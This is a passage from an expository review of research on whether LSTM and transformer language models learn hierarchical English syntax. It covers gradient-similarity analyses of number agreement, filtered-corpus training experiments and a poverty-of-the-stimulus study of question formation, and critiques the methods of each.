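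Final accuracy is also a poor measure of preference. A network can favour one kind of structure and still master another if it gets enough examples, and these networks went through the text 40 times. Comparing how quickly they learned each version would be more informative. McCoy and colleagues' design comes closer to measuring preference because its training sentences fit more than one rule.

Reversal preserves much of the hierarchical structure, since a phrase read backwards is still a phrase, and it leaves the English before each marker unchanged. The repetitions are a better example of a pattern with no hierarchy. The test sentences also kept their original combinations of content words, so familiar combinations could have helped the LSTM on the original and reversed versions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about lexical cues.

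Mitchell and Bowers then looked for a common mechanism behind the correct answers. For each sentence, they computed the gradient vector g, which measures how the difference between the network's scores for the singular and plural verbs would change with each weight in the LSTM layers. If two sentences have similar vectors, their score differences depend on the same weights in similar ways, so training on one sentence would affect the other.

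The cosine similarity was typically about 0.35 for different verbs after the same sentence beginning, and close to zero for entirely different sentences. It also tended to be slightly positive when one sentence needed a singular verb and the other a plural one, so training on the singular sentence would make the wrong form more likely in the plural one. Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the network has no unified concept of number agreement and handles different cases with different weights.

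The measure is partly sensitive to vocabulary, however. At a single step, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of an error signal δ and the input x that the matrix receives. The similarity of two such gradients is therefore

cos(g₁, g₂) = cos(δ₁, δ₂) × cos(x₁, x₂)

If two sentences use a mechanism almost identically, so that their error signals have a similarity of 0.9, but their words have a similarity of only 0.1, the result is the product, 0.09. Summing over the steps of a whole sentence complicates the formula but doesn't remove the problem. Shared words may also explain why the normal and reversed versions of the same sentence had a similarity of about 0.7, since both versions have the same opening words and the same verb under test. Lakretz and colleagues found that the same few units carry number across several constructions, which is another reason to doubt that each case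 has its own mechanism.

### Removing constructions from ordinary text

Artificial languages give tight control but leave out most of English. Filtered-corpus training starts from natural text instead and deletes every sentence that contains a chosen construction. Patil (2024), in *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, trained LSTMs and transformers of similar size on full and filtered text, then compared them on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

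change in accuracy = accuracy after filtered training − accuracy after full training

One filter removes sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A network trained on the remaining text can't have memorised such sentences, or the word-class sequence "noun, preposition, noun, verb" as a subject followed by its verb. If it still assigns a higher probability to "doesn't" than to "don't", it must have generalised from other constructions. Other filters test lexical generalisation, the use of a familiar construction with words that never appeared in it during training.

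The fifteen filters cover 31 of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. Patil found that filtering lowered accuracy only slightly overall. *Finding Structure in Language Models*, which presents the same project, also describes the effect on grammatical judgements as quite low for both architectures. The transformers predicted ordinary text better, but the LSTMs did equally well on the tests of grammatical generalisation.

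An LSTM therefore doesn't need examples of a construction to make many correct judgements about it. But a small change after filtering is weaker evidence of this for any set on which the fully trained network was already close to chance, since its accuracy had little room to fall. The network can also learn cruder rules from the filtered text. For example, a rule that the verb agrees with the first noun would give the right answer for "A sketch of lights", even if the network had seen no such subjects in training.

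Three of Patil's filters come from an experiment on recurrent language models that Jumelet and colleagues published in 2021. It concerned words such as "ever", which need an environment such as a negative sentence or a question. The researchers made nine versions of the training text, each with these words removed from one kind of environment. The networks generally still treated the words as allowed there. Memorizing pairs such as "no" and "ever" would not help in an environment where "ever" had never occurred, so the networks must have learned something that the environments have in common.

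*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* returns to the choice between rules for forming questions and applies this method to a mixture of transcribed speech and simple written text. The researchers removed the sentences that would show a learner which auxiliary to move, about 0.2 per cent of the total, and made a matched version of the text that included them. They trained three LSTMs on each amount of text.

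| Words of training text | Islands, filtered | Questions, filtered | Questions, examples restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 74.7% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| 30 million | 79.0% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| 50 million | 82.9% | 45.8% | 48.2% |

The LSTMs did well on islands, the places where English forbids a gap. They scored higher than transformers trained on the same text, which scored 68 to 72 per cent, and 5-gram count models, which scored 58 to 61 per cent, so short word sequences cannot explain most of their success. Their accuracy on questions stayed close to chance and fell as the training text grew, as did the separation between relative clauses in the priming experiments. Restoring the informative sentences made little difference.

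This appears to confirm on more natural text what McCoy and colleagues found in their artificial language, that LSTMs do not readily learn the hierarchical rule for questions. But the test pairs may understate how well the networks learned that rule. The grammatical sentence "Can the man the boy did see explain?" contains the emphatic "did see", while its ungrammatical partner, "Did the man the boy see can explain?", does not. A network could give the first sentence a lower probability because "did see" is uncommon in statements, whichever rule it had learned. Pairs that use only "can" and "will" as auxiliaries would avoid this problem.
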